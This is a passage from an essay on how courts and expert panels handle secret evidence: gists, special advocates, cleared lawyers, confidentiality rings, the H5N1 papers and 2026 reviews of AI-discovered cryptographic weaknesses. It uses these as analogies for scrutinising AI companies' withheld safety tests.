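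Middle East Eye reported that on the last day of the hearing, in December 2025, the judges sent out Ammori's own lawyers, the press and the public so that the government could present its secret evidence. The judges still ruled against the Home Secretary in February 2026, finding that she had not followed her own policy on banning organisations and that the ban interfered too much with freedom of speech and assembly.

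The Court of Appeal held a closed session of its own, according to Middle East Eye's *Palestine Action ban disproportionately impacts Palestinians, UK court hears*, and reversed the decision in June. It found that the earlier judges had given too little weight to the Home Secretary's view of the danger, according to its press summary, *Huda Ammori v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026). The court described future risks to people and property as perhaps the most important factor, and relied on experts' assessments that the group's actions were becoming more serious. It also wrote a closed judgment about the secret material the Home Secretary had relied on, according to a passage of the open judgment quoted in Culture Matters' protest poem *The margin of appreciation*.

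Ammori appealed again, and the Supreme Court, which heard the case in November 2026, has not yet ruled. The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026) reports her argument that only one per cent of the group's activities could count as terrorism. Outsiders can check this figure roughly against the open judgments, in which the courts refer to 385 direct actions since 2020 and three terrorist incidents, or 0.8%. They can't check the forecast of worse to come in the same way, because they don't know how much of it, if any, depends on the closed material, or whether the special advocates weakened that part of the government's case.

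## Summaries of secret evidence

A special advocate who has read the closed file can rarely ask the excluded person about it. But the government can give that person a gist, a summary that omits whatever must stay secret. If the gist says he allegedly attended a certain meeting, he can explain why he went, or show that he was elsewhere, without knowing who reported him.

In 1998 American immigration officials detained Hany Kiareldeen, a Palestinian living in New Jersey, largely on secret evidence. Their unclassified summaries of that evidence eventually included a claim that he had met one of the World Trade Center bombers at his home in Nutley about a week before the 1993 attack. Kiareldeen produced evidence that he had not lived in Nutley at the time. An immigration judge ruled in his favour, and in October 1999 a federal judge ordered his release after about 19 months in detention. A judge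 who saw only the secret file would have had little reason to check where Kiareldeen had lived.

### From closed file to gist

In Britain, government lawyers and intelligence officials write the first draft of the summary, or gist. They decide which passages of the closed documents the excluded person can see in full and which only in summary. The agency that supplied the information checks the wording, because a harmless-looking date or place may identify an informer to somebody who was there. The special advocate then argues in a closed hearing that the gist should reveal more, and may propose other wording. The judge, who can compare the gist with the file, settles any remaining disagreements.

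In civil cases under the 2013 Act, the judge must consider ordering a summary but doesn't have to order one. If the government refuses to provide a summary that the judge has ordered, it faces the usual consequences of refusing disclosure. It may be unable to use material that supports its case, or may have to concede a point on which the material supports the other side. Either could leave its case too weak to win.

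### Enough to give instructions

The European Court of Human Rights set a minimum for these summaries in *A v United Kingdom* (2009), which concerned foreigners whom Britain had detained without trial after September 2001. The judges accepted that special advocates could make up for some secrecy, but only if the detainee knew enough to give them useful instructions. Their example was an allegation that a man had attended a training camp at a stated place between stated dates. He could answer this with an alibi or another reason for being there, even if the government disclosed none of its evidence.

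The court applied this test to nine of the detainees. Five had received allegations about particular meetings, documents or purchases, and the court decided that they had been able to defend themselves. Two others knew little more than that the government considered them members of named extremist groups, which was too vague.

The remaining two men had received detailed allegations about money. One knew that the government was relying on large sums that had passed through his bank account, and the other knew that it thought he had raised money by fraud. But the evidence connecting the money with terrorism was entirely closed. The court ruled for both men because they could not answer the part of the case that mattered. So a detailed gist can still fail if the detail concerns the wrong step in the argument.

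Four months later, in *AF (No 3)* (2009), the House of Lords applied the ruling to control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements and contacts without a criminal trial. Nine Law Lords held that a suspect must know enough about the allegations to give "effective instructions" to his lawyers, however strong the closed evidence looks. They rejected the Court of Appeal's view that a hearing could be fair without a gist if the judge was sure that nothing the suspect said could make a difference. The government can still withhold its sources and the details of its evidence.

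Lord Phillips, who gave the leading judgment, pointed out that judges can't always tell when a reply would be useless. The government needed only reasonable suspicion to impose a control order, and officials may reasonably suspect someone because they have misread a fact that he could explain. Lord Hoffmann agreed with the result only because he felt bound by the European court, whose decision he thought wrong and likely to destroy the control order system. The Home Secretary revoked AF's order rather than tell him more, but the government kept using control orders against others until it replaced them with a similar system.

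### Two gists of the same file

An invented case shows what the minimum requires. Suppose an informer tells MI5 that Samir, who owns a bakery, gave two brothers £2,000 in its back room on the evening of 9 March, just after one of them said the money was for an attack. A court later convicts the brothers of planning a bombing, and the Home Secretary wants to impose restrictions on Samir. Only four people were in the room, so a gist with the date and place would tell Samir who the informer was.

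The government's first draft reads, "You have associated with extremists and given them support." This summary would fail because Samir, who has served thousands of customers, can only deny the allegation, and his special advocate learns nothing from the denial.

The second draft reads: "That spring you gave about £2,000 to the two brothers, after one of them had told you it was for an attack." This would probably pass. Samir can reply that he was paying for a second-hand oven and that the brothers never mentioned an attack. He can show the advertisement and the oven, and name the electrician who installed it. The informer is also safer, because the information could have come from anyone either brother had talked to. If the government cut the second half of the sentence, Samir would be in the same position as the two men in *A v United Kingdom* who knew about the money but not about its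 supposed link to terrorism.

The rule for valuing a test, described earlier, shows roughly how much the wording matters. Suppose excluded people can expose half of all unsound allegations with the precise gist but only one in twenty with the vague one, and never defeat a sound allegation with either. If an allegation survives a challenge based on the precise gist, the odds that it is sound double, so an observer who was 50% confident that it was sound becomes 67% confident. With the vague gist, the same observer reaches only 51%.

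### Where the minimum does not apply

The Home Office suspended Kashif Tariq, an immigration officer, in 2006 and withdrew his security clearance after police arrested his brother and a cousin over a suspected plot to blow up airliners. Police released the brother without charge, but a court later convicted the cousin. The Home Office thought others might try to make Tariq abuse his position, though it did not suggest he had been involved in the plot. He sued for racial and religious discrimination, and the Home Office defended itself partly with closed evidence.

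In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), the Supreme Court decided by eight votes to one that Tariq had no right to the minimum gist. He was seeking compensation, and his liberty was not at stake. Requiring a gist in every case could also have forced the Home Office to concede an unfounded claim because its defence was secret. Lord Kerr dissented because he thought any fair trial required a party to know the opposing case well enough to answer it. The European court rejected Tariq's complaint in 2018.

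Courts have since decided case by case which situations resemble AF's and which resemble Tariq's. In 2010 the Court of Appeal required a gist for Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank that the Treasury had shut out of Britain's financial system. The same year, it refused to guarantee a gist to people facing deportation on national security grounds, because the fair trial article of the European Convention on Human Rights does not cover deportation. Parliament had first created special advocates for people in this position. In 2018 the Supreme Court also declined to guarantee a gist to people who challenge search warrants.

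The European court took a stricter view of deportation in 2020, when it found that two Pakistani students expelled by Romania had learned too little about the reasons. But the ruling relied on a separate protocol to the convention, and Britain has not ratified that protocol.

These decisions depend mostly on how much the excluded person stands to lose. By that standard, someone who doubts an AI company's threat model would have a weak claim to a summary, since their liberty isn't at stake. But Lord Phillips's point about misread facts applies whatever the stakes. Skeptics may notice a mistake in the threat model, so a legislature might want them to have a summary even if it doesn't owe them one.

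### The American system of substitutes

American prosecutors often face the opposite problem, in which the defendant already knows the secrets. A former spy on trial can threaten to reveal them in court unless the government drops the case, a tactic known as "graymail". Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA) in 1980 to deal with it.

Before trial, the prosecution normally has to give the defence information that might help it. Under CIPA, the judge can let prosecutors delete classified parts, summarise them, or admit the facts the documents would tend to prove. Prosecutors usually make this request to the judge alone. If the defendant wants to use classified information at trial, he must say in advance what it is. At the government's request, the judge then holds a hearing and rules, item by item, on whether the defence may use it.

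If the judge rules an item relevant and admissible, the government can offer a substitute, either a summary or an admission. In a trial over whether a defendant lied about a secret base, for example, the government might admit that the base existed and that his superiors knew about it, but keep its location out of the evidence. The judge must accept the substitute if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense" as the original would.

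The American test is more demanding than the British minimum. In *AF (No 3)* the Law Lords asked whether the suspect knew enough to respond, while an American judge has to ask what the defence would lose by not having the original. CIPA mostly concerns secrets that might help the accused, because American prosecutors generally can't convict someone with evidence he has not seen, whereas a British gist often summarises evidence that the government will use against the suspect.

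If no substitute is good enough, the Attorney General can forbid disclosure, but the judge will then normally dismiss the charges. If dismissing them all would be excessive, the judge can drop only some of them, decide the disputed point against the government, or exclude a witness's testimony. In 1989 the government prosecuted Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief in Costa Rica, for lying about secret aid to Nicaraguan rebels. The trial judge found the government's proposed substitutes inadequate, Attorney General Dick Thornburgh blocked the release of the classified information, and the judge dismissed the whole case. An appeals court upheld the dismissal the next year.

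A judge who approves a summary may not know what the defence would have done with the full document. In 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia partly addressed this problem in the case of Abraham Lemma, whom prosecutors accused of passing secrets to a foreign government. The court refused to let his lawyers argue with prosecutors over what to withhold, because that would defeat the purpose of the rules. But it let them describe their planned defence to the judge in a brief that prosecutors would not see, so the judge could read the secret documents with that defence in mind.

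### The Alien Terrorist Removal Court

In 1996 Congress created the Alien Terrorist Removal Court to deport foreigners accused of terrorism when the evidence against them is classified. The Chief Justice picks its five judges from the ordinary federal courts. The government brought no cases there until July 2026, when it applied to remove Nazira Haji Zada, a 47-year-old Afghan with US permanent residence who lived in Fort Worth, Texas.

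Under the U.S. Code, the judge examines the classified evidence privately, and the person facing removal from the country learns of it only through an unclassified summary. The government writes the summary, and the judge decides whether it is enough for that person to prepare a defence. If it is not, the government can revise it, and if the revised version is also inadequate, the case normally ends.

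As an exception, the American statute lets the hearing continue without a summary if the judge finds that the person's presence in the country and the release of a summary would each probably cause serious and irreparable harm to national security, or death or serious injury. *AF (No 3)* contains no such exception. The statute can therefore deny the person a summary in the cases where the allegations are gravest and a mistake would be worst for them.

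The chief judge, Joan Ericksen, heard the government's lawyers in private on 16 July, the day after they applied. According to her order, which the law professor Steve Vladeck (2026) quotes in *The Alien Terrorist Removal Court’s First Case*, she had questions about how the woman's alleged actions fitted the parts of the law the government cited. The answers persuaded her that the government "could benefit from the opportunity for more thoughtful consideration". She gave it until 22 July to file more, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Attorney General submits first case ever to Alien Terrorist Removal Court* (2026).

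The FBI arrested Haji Zada on 28 July, and the first public hearing took place two days later. In *Dispatch* (2026), the journalist Peter Beck describes how Ericksen asked the government's lawyer, Hayden O'Byrne, to state the allegations in plain English. O'Byrne answered that the Justice Department had determined that Haji Zada was an "alien terrorist". Ericksen asked again and got almost the same answer. After a third request, O'Byrne read out the unclassified summary nearly word for word.

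According to the summary, Haji Zada had pledged loyalty to the Islamic State, taught her children its ideology, and supported her son and son-in-law's plan for a mass shooting on election day in 2024. Both men had pleaded guilty to crimes connected with the plot, but prosecutors had never charged her. The government also alleged that she had hidden all this from her husband, along with a plan to move the family to territory the group controlled. Law & Crime's *'Pledged loyalty to ISIS'* (2026) quotes the FBI as attributing the information to a "reliable source" whose reporting others had repeatedly corroborated.

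By the standard of the British cases, this summary is mixed. It names the plot and the people involved, so she could have described what she knew about the plot. But it doesn't explain what she did to support the plot, or when and how she pledged loyalty. It includes an assurance about the informant's past record, but not whether the informant saw any of these things or only heard about them.

A press release from the Justice Department went further and alleged that she had signed a contract to sell the family's house to help pay for the attack. People could check this claim. NOTUS's *A Judge Demanded More Info From the U.S* reports that defence lawyers in the earlier criminal case had traced it to messages from the son-in-law to a supposed recruiter. He later told the FBI that what he had written was false. Property records show that the family still owns the house. Someone could still have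 signed a contract for a sale that fell through, but the allegation gave the defence something definite to investigate, which the word "supported" did not.

The lawyers also disagreed about who could read the classified file. Vladeck reads the statute as guaranteeing a permanent resident a security-cleared "special attorney", who can challenge the secret evidence before the judge but may not discuss it with the client. An attorney who reveals it faces at least ten years in prison. However, the statute provides for this attorney in hearings that go ahead without a summary, so the government could argue that a person who receives a summary doesn't get the attorney. O'Byrne cited the same part of the statute at the hearing, and Beck found his argument unclear. Ericksen told the government to put its argument in writing, and said she would presume that cleared defence lawyers could see the evidence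 unless the government gave her a "pretty strong reason" otherwise.

The government still refused to hand over the file without an order. Haji Zada's public defenders complained that they would have to argue for her release "completely blind". On 10 August Ericksen postponed the release hearing and ordered the government to disclose all the unclassified facts it relied on. The government also had to explain, for each classified item, why showing it to the defence lawyers would endanger national security. Having to justify each item separately makes it harder for the government to hide a weak claim of secrecy behind a strong one. A week later, in the Alien Terrorist Removal Court's *Order to Confer* (2026), Ericksen noted that Haji Zada herself had to show that she was unlikely to flee and would not endanger anyone in order to win release. The order put off the challenges to the court's constitutionality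 until both sides had filed full arguments.

Ericksen never had to decide them. On 11 September the Justice Department announced that it had deported Haji Zada to Afghanistan after she consulted her lawyers, accepted the label "alien terrorist" and gave up her permanent residence. The government had asked the court to approve its summary, but the court's *Public Filings* page lists no ruling on whether the summary was adequate, so the statute's main protection went untested in its first case.

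Her concession is also hard to interpret as evidence. She might have conceded because the file was accurate, but an innocent person might also concede after six weeks in jail with no date for a release hearing and only a few paragraphs to respond to.

Before the case ended, Vladeck had argued for abolishing the court or at least reforming it substantially. The government can use it to deport someone on evidence that the person never sees, and has to show only that the allegation is more likely true than not. Unlike green card holders, other foreigners get no special attorney. If the judge also dispenses with the summary, they may never learn why they were deported. CBS News' *DOJ tests limits of secretive, never-before-used court to deport suspected terrorist* (2026) adds that people facing deportation there can't challenge how the government collected its evidence. Haji Zada's lawyer called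 the procedure a "runaround" that let prosecutors avoid the higher standard of proof in a criminal trial.

But Vladeck also thought that the court offered judges with lifetime appointments, which ordinary deportation hearings lack. Immigration judges work for the Justice Department, which is also the side asking for the deportation. Dawgert (2026), in *How the ATRC Could Be Good for the U.S. Immigration System*, had concerns about fairness but similarly suggested that the court could be more legitimate than the existing process. By contrast, Lee (2026), in *Dangerous Warning Signs from the First-Ever ATRC Case*, published after the deportation, thought the case showed that the court endangers democratic rights.

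### What the reader of a summary cannot see

In the bakery example, suppose the informer also told MI5 that the brothers had unloaded something large and heavy from a van that evening. Officials might leave this out of the gist because it seemed unimportant. The gist would still be true, but Samir would not know that the government's file supported his story about the oven. A special advocate who had read the file could make the connection once Samir mentioned an oven, but not if an officer had left the detail out of his report and it never reached the file.

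Summaries can also mislead by sounding more certain than the original. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies completed a classified assessment of Iraq's weapons and published an unclassified version a few days later. The classified text said "we assess" that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons, but the public version stated it as fact. It also left out the Air Force's doubts that Iraq was building drones to spread biological agents. The Senate intelligence committee concluded in 2004 that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public. Readers in 2002 could dispute the claims they saw, but they could not have known that some of the government's own experts disagreed.

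Letting the other side choose what goes into a summary can reduce the drafter's control. Zacarias Moussaoui, whom the United States prosecuted over the attacks of September 2001, wanted testimony from captured members of al-Qaeda. The government would not produce them and offered summaries of what they had told interrogators. In 2004 an appeals court, using CIPA as a guide, ordered that the defence first pick passages from the government's summaries, after which prosecutors could ask for others needed for completeness. At his sentencing in 2006 the jury heard Khalid Sheikh Mohammed's account that Moussaoui had been meant for a later attack. The jury did not impose the death penalty, and three jurors wrote on the verdict form that he had known little about the September plot.

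Moussaoui's lawyers still had to choose from what the interrogators had written down. In 2007 prosecutors told the courts that the CIA had wrongly denied having recordings of such interrogations, and that it had found two videotapes and an audiotape. They said the recordings made no difference to his case. But for several years the defence and the judges had relied on summaries without knowing there were recordings to compare them with.

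Anthropic's public statements in 2023 about biological weapons summarized its withheld tests so vaguely that 1a3orn could only object that a comparison with web searches might be missing. Suppose the company had added that 20 experts using the model finished a set of planning tasks 15% sooner than 20 similar experts using only the internet. A skeptic could then have asked how the company matched the two groups, or whether saving 15% of the planning time would matter to an attacker who couldn't complete the laboratory work. The added details would not have revealed a pathogen or a method, although some threat models are so simple that even a summary would be hazardous.

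The skeptic would still have to trust that the company had not run a second set of tasks on which the model made no difference. Lemma's judge let the defence explain its case before deciding what the government could leave out. Skeptics could similarly send their questions to an independent person who had read the full results. That person could refuse to approve a summary that left out the answers, including whether the company had run any other tests.

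## Cleared lawyers and cleared experts

Sometimes a court lets the excluded party's own lawyer or expert read the secret evidence and keep working for that party, as long as they don't pass the evidence on. Unlike a special advocate, a cleared lawyer can still meet the client, plan the case and look for witnesses. Their review should test the evidence more thoroughly than a summary would allow, because they already know the client's side.

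### Reading the file at Guantánamo

In 2004 the US Supreme Court ruled that prisoners at Guantánamo Bay could petition for habeas corpus, which means asking a judge to decide whether their detention was lawful. Private lawyers took on hundreds of these cases, mostly without pay. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008) the Court held that the Constitution guaranteed this right. It left the trial judges in Washington to work out how to handle classified evidence, as Barak-Erez and Waxman describe.

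The judges let the prisoners' lawyers read much of the classified evidence on strict conditions. Each lawyer needed a security clearance, which the government normally gives only to American citizens after a background investigation, and had to sign a promise not to disclose classified information. The evidence stayed in a secure facility in Crystal City, Virginia. Lawyers had to read it there and write any court filing that mentioned it on the facility's computers, so a lawyer from Boston had to travel to Virginia to check one sentence. Lawyers who broke the rules could lose their clearance, be punished for contempt of court, or go to prison under the laws that protect national secrets.

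Lawyers could not tell a client anything classified unless it had come from him. They also had to treat whatever he told them as classified until a "privilege team" had reviewed their notes. The team consisted of government lawyers and intelligence staff who took no part in the prisoners' court cases.

Like a special advocate, the lawyer could not ask the client directly about a secret allegation. But the lawyer could spend two days asking him where he had slept in a particular winter and who had travelled with him, then compare his answers with the file. The lawyer could also find the client's relatives or his old employer.

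The court's rules presumed that each lawyer also needed to know the classified evidence in related cases, and lawyers could discuss it with one another. They could therefore routinely make the kind of comparison that had exposed the two British passport stories by luck. This was useful because some prisoners had informed on many others. One of them, a Yemeni named Yasim Basardah, had accused dozens of men, and several judges came to distrust him.

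The government could still keep some evidence from cleared lawyers. Barak-Erez and Waxman note that it could withhold protected material until a lawyer asked for it, which is hard to do without knowing the material exists. In 2009 an appeals court also ruled that judges could order the government to show classified material to a cleared lawyer only if this was necessary for a meaningful review and no substitute would do.

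### An allegation made three times

Huzaifa Parhat, a Uighur from western China, had fled to Afghanistan and was living in a Uighur camp there when American aircraft bombed it in 2001. A panel of military officers at Guantánamo accepted that he regarded China, not the United States, as his enemy. It still classed him as an enemy combatant, because the camp allegedly belonged to a Uighur group with links to al-Qaeda and the Taliban.

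In *Parhat v. Gates* (2008), three judges of the appeals court in Washington reviewed that decision under a different law from the one in the habeas cases. The evidence about the group came mainly from four classified intelligence documents, which described what it had "reportedly" done or was "said to" have done but seldom gave a source. The government argued that the claims were reliable because they appeared in at least three of the documents. Judge Merrick Garland answered with a line from Lewis Carroll's poem *The Hunting of the Snark*, in which a captain declares that whatever he says three times is true.

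Parhat's lawyers had read the classified record and argued that the documents might all be repeating one source. They made a credible case that, for at least some of the claims, the source was the Chinese government, which had its own reasons to call Uighurs terrorists. Judges reading alone might have noticed the repetition, but the lawyers could also suggest where the claims had come from and why that source might be biased.

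The government also argued that its departments would not have put unreliable statements in intelligence documents. The judges replied that this came close to treating whatever the government said as true. They held that the government had to supply enough information for somebody to assess whether its claims were reliable, and that it had not done so. It did not always have to name its sources or stop using second-hand evidence. The court ordered the government to release Parhat, transfer him or give him a new hearing. He left for Bermuda a year later.

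The judges also rejected the government's request to keep some unclassified parts of the record from the public, because its reasons were so general that they would have applied to more than a hundred other cases. Companies often give equally general reasons for redacting AI safety reports.

In November 2008 a trial judge applied similar reasoning to the men whose case had established the right to habeas. The government accused six Algerians of planning to travel to Afghanistan to fight. For five of them, the only evidence was a classified report from one unnamed source. The judge could not tell how reliable the source was, so he ordered their release. He found separate evidence against the sixth.

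Mark Denbeaux and colleagues at Seton Hall University later found that prisoners won about 59% of the 34 habeas cases that trial judges decided before July 2010, but only one of the next 12. The later cases probably differed from the earlier ones, but the appeals court had also told trial judges to be less demanding of the government's evidence. In 2011 it ruled in the case of Adnan Latif, a Yemeni prisoner, that judges should presume an official interrogation report accurately records what the prisoner said, unless he can rebut this. One judge dissented, noting that the court knew little about how officials had produced the report. The lawyers had the same clearances and secure facility after 2010 as before, but the judges gave less weight to the doubts they raised.

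### Confidentiality rings

Companies that sue each other have long used a commercial version of this procedure. A drug company may need to see its rival's manufacturing records to prove that the rival copied a patented process, and the rival will worry about what else the company might learn from them. English judges set up a confidentiality ring, a list of named people who may read the documents after promising the court to keep them secret. American judges issue protective orders, which often reserve the most sensitive documents for "attorneys' eyes only". Outside lawyers and independent experts can usually read these, but none of the client's employees can.

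The lawyers can still advise the client based on what they have read. A lawyer might tell a chief executive to settle because the company's case is weaker than it looks, but be unable to explain why. This only works if the client trusts the lawyer, which is one reason courts prefer to let each side choose its own lawyers.

American courts bar people from seeing confidential evidence based on what they could do with it. Since a 1984 appeals court ruling, the main test for lawyers has been whether they take part in "competitive decisionmaking", such as advising on prices or product design. The standard order for patent cases in northern California, where many technology companies are based, rules out experts who have worked for either party or a competitor of either. It also bars lawyers and experts who have read highly confidential technical material from helping to write patent applications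 in the same field for two years. Even honest people can't unlearn what they have read, and they may not remember where an idea came from.

The same standard order gives source code extra protection. The owner puts the code on a computer with no internet connection in a locked room. The other side's experts can read and search it but not copy it, except to print limited extracts for use in court. The owner may watch them to make sure they don't record anything, but not to learn what they are looking for. Britain's special advocates are less able to keep their lines of inquiry private, since their questions about the file may pass through the government's lawyers.

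This kind of inspection sometimes finds a great deal. In 2011, after ten months' work, NASA engineers reported that they had found no electronic fault that explained sudden acceleration in some Toyota cars. Michael Barr, an expert for people suing Toyota, then led a team that examined the code for much longer in a guarded room. He told an Oklahoma jury in 2013 that the code contained faults that could cause unintended acceleration. He also testified that NASA, relying on what Toyota said, had believed the car's main memory had a protection it lacked. The jury found against Toyota. The court kept Barr's 800-page report secret, so other engineers could not properly compare it with NASA's.

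A confidentiality order can also delay news of a fault. In 2016 a federal judge ordered New York City's medical examiner to show the defence the code of its program for analysing mixed DNA samples. The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, found that the program sometimes discarded data without telling its users. The laboratory maintained that this made little difference. It had used the program in more than a thousand cases, but Adams could not warn the other defendants because he had read the code under a protective order. The judge lifted the order in October 2017 at the request of the news organisation ProPublica, which published the code.

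Judges can punish a breach as contempt of court, which in England carries up to two years in prison. Most breaches are careless. During Apple's patent dispute with Samsung, Samsung's lawyers failed to black out the terms of Apple's licence deals in an expert's report, and dozens of Samsung employees had access to the report. The mistake emerged after a Samsung executive reportedly told Nokia, one of Apple's partners in those deals, that he knew the terms. In 2014 a judge made the law firm pay about $2 million towards Apple's and Nokia's legal costs.

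The owner of the secret often objects to the expert the other side most wants. Foundem, a price-comparison website, accused Google of unfairly pushing it down the search results. Google applied to have parts of the claim thrown out, relying on confidential documents about how its search engine worked. Foundem wanted its expert, Philipp Klöckner, to read them. Google objected that he advised other websites on how to rank higher in its results and could hardly avoid using what he learned. That work also qualified him to understand the documents. In 2020 the High Court in London told Google to choose between letting Klöckner read the documents and withdrawing them from its application.

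An AI company could make the same objection to almost any good reviewer of its secret tests, since the people who understand such tests best tend to work for its competitors or advise them. Unless somebody can make the company choose, as the judge did with Google, it can reject the reviewer and keep citing the tests.

### The bird flu papers

The US government tried a version of expert review on hazardous biology in 2011. The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it very rarely passed between people. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each led a team that altered the virus to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health, which had funded both projects, asked the National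 Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to read the papers before publication.

The board's members were mostly scientists, with some experts in security and law, and its advice was not binding. In late 2011 they agreed unanimously that the journals should publish the general findings but leave out the methods and the details of the mutations, because they thought the full papers might help someone start a pandemic. They also wanted the government to give the missing details to researchers and health officials who needed them, which would have meant clearing readers around the world.

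Officials never found a practical way to do this. Somebody would have had to decide which laboratories in dozens of countries should get the details, and American rules on exports and on access to government records were also obstacles. Many flu specialists had already seen the work or heard about it, including at a conference in Malta that September. In February 2012 a meeting of mostly flu experts at the World Health Organization in Geneva favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

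The American board met again on 29 and 30 March. This time the members had revised versions of the papers, heard from Fouchier and Kawaoka, and received a classified briefing. They voted 18 to 0 for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. The majority concluded that the papers would not immediately enable anyone to cause a pandemic, and that knowing the mutations could help countries watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. The government had also just announced a new policy for overseeing such research. Both papers came out by the end of June.

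The experiments were essentially the same ones the board had considered in 2011. Part of the difference was that the authors had made their results clearer. Fouchier's revised paper stressed that ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died of it, whereas early reports had made the virus seem both highly contagious and deadly. Experts who read the whole manuscript can still misjudge a danger if they can't question the researchers.

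The epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted no, complained in a leaked letter to the National Institutes of Health that officials had chosen the second meeting's agenda and speakers in a way that favoured publication. The board had heard at length from the researchers, who wanted their papers published, but he thought it had not heard enough from disinterested experts who considered the work too dangerous to publish. Reviewers' conclusions may therefore depend on whom they hear from as well as on what they read.

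### The lattice results

Cryptographers carried out a quicker review in November 2026. Most encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Its replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, mostly rely on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. An unreleased Anthropic model had found new results about lattice problems.

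Rumours of a breakthrough were spreading before Anthropic published anything. On 29 November, Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) had launched and that no public evidence confirmed a practical break. CIRG's 21 listed members, mostly academics, serve in a personal capacity and advise on how to disclose a broken code and warn the people who rely on it.

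Anthropic had shown its results to several of the members on 16 November, and Matishak and Martin report that it also showed them to the US government. Anthropic published the results on 30 November. The same day, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gave the public an expert opinion to read alongside the papers.

The main result is a way for a quantum computer to attack structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic patterns make encryption faster but may also help an attacker. The attack's running time grows roughly as n^(c log n), where n is the size of each structured block and c depends on the number of blocks and other details. This growth is much slower than experts had expected. The American standards have n = 256, and the logarithm of 256 to base 2 is 8. If c were 1, the attack would take about 256^8, or 2^64, steps, few enough to be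 alarming. But CIRG, which used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate its cost, found that even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. Someone who knew only the general form of the result could easily have overestimated the threat.

The group concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking the standards, and that older attacks need much less computation, though they too are far from feasible. It also expected the new attack to improve soon, and advised people to keep moving to post-quantum encryption at the highest security level they could manage.

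The reviewers were not neutral about lattices. One of them, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, helped design the schemes behind two of the standards. Five months earlier, The cr.yp.to blog (2026), written by the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, had criticised papers by Lyubashevsky and another future member, Chris Peikert. It said the papers rested strong security claims on an assumption about "ideal" lattices that no expert would now advocate relying on. Bernstein is not on the group's list of members, although its website invites others to contribute. But the assessment doesn't look like a defence of the members' own work, because it traces the attack to the algebraic structure in the standards and urges governments to standardise alternatives based on different mathematics, even if they are somewhat less efficient.

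Readers didn't have to settle whether the reviewers were biased, because they could read the papers. Keegan Ryan of the security company Trail of Bits did so, and concluded within a day that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography (Ryan (2026), *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). The two-week confidential review gave experts time to prepare an explanation, which outsiders could then check.

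Anthropic's negative results were harder to check. The company told the group that it had found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. The value of that report depends on how hard the company looked, which is d in the test described earlier. CIRG therefore asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had withstood attack, and how much effort they had put into each.

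### Discoveries that outsiders have not seen

Two days after the lattice papers appeared, American agencies issued the warning about encryption already in use. Many readers assumed the two were connected, but Matishak and Martin could not tell at first whether the agencies meant Anthropic's published research. A 3 December statement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), which sets American encryption standards, didn't settle the matter. NIST said it had assessed the research Anthropic had reported and remained confident in the post-quantum standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, observed that the statement named no affected algorithm and seemed not to address the unpublished findings.

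On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the warning concerned separate discoveries. Each company had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some current encryption while testing unreleased models and had reported them to the government. The companies said the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

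The US government and the two companies therefore know many or all of the details. Soghoian reports that the chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles a large share of internet traffic, said his company had received a briefing. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reports that seven other technology companies joined Cloudflare in supporting the government's advice. However, a company could sign such a statement without seeing the mathematics. No independent group has published an assessment like the one of the lattice results.

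Everyone else has had to rely on the wording of the announcements, which was inconsistent. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in its own notice on the same day that it played down the danger in a joint statement with two other agencies. Both descriptions could be true of a weakness that nobody can exploit yet. But Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that nobody has said whether the discoveries break any system completely or only weaken the assumptions behind it.

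Experts looked for clues in the NSA's technical guidance. The agency told operators of sensitive government networks to remove several unapproved methods, some of them common on ordinary websites. But Matishak and Martin report that it suggested a larger version of RSA, a widely used method, as a stopgap. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a well-known cryptography library, inferred from the list that the secret might be an attack using ordinary computers on 256-bit elliptic curves, another common method. The security writer Bruce Schneier reported that a reliable source had told him one such curve was "broken", a word cryptographers use even when an attack is too slow to carry out. Cloudflare's chief executive advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. Soghoian, who collected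 these comments, feared that panic would lead to a rushed and expensive upgrade that could take important systems offline.

An independent panel could have read the findings and told the public how large a computer an attack would need, or how long defenders probably had. That would have helped a bank more than another statement that the threat was not immediate. The companies have a better argument for not naming the algorithm. Two of them found weaknesses separately, so a third developer with a capable model might need little more than a hint about where to look. If Valsorda is right, though, anyone who read the NSA's list carefully already had that hint.

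The companies' own plans are some evidence that the danger is serious. They said they would finish moving their systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, which would be an expensive response to a minor weakness. But the plans don't show clearly whether a practical attack already exists, because the companies might also move early if they reasonably feared that the next model would find one.

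### What clearance costs

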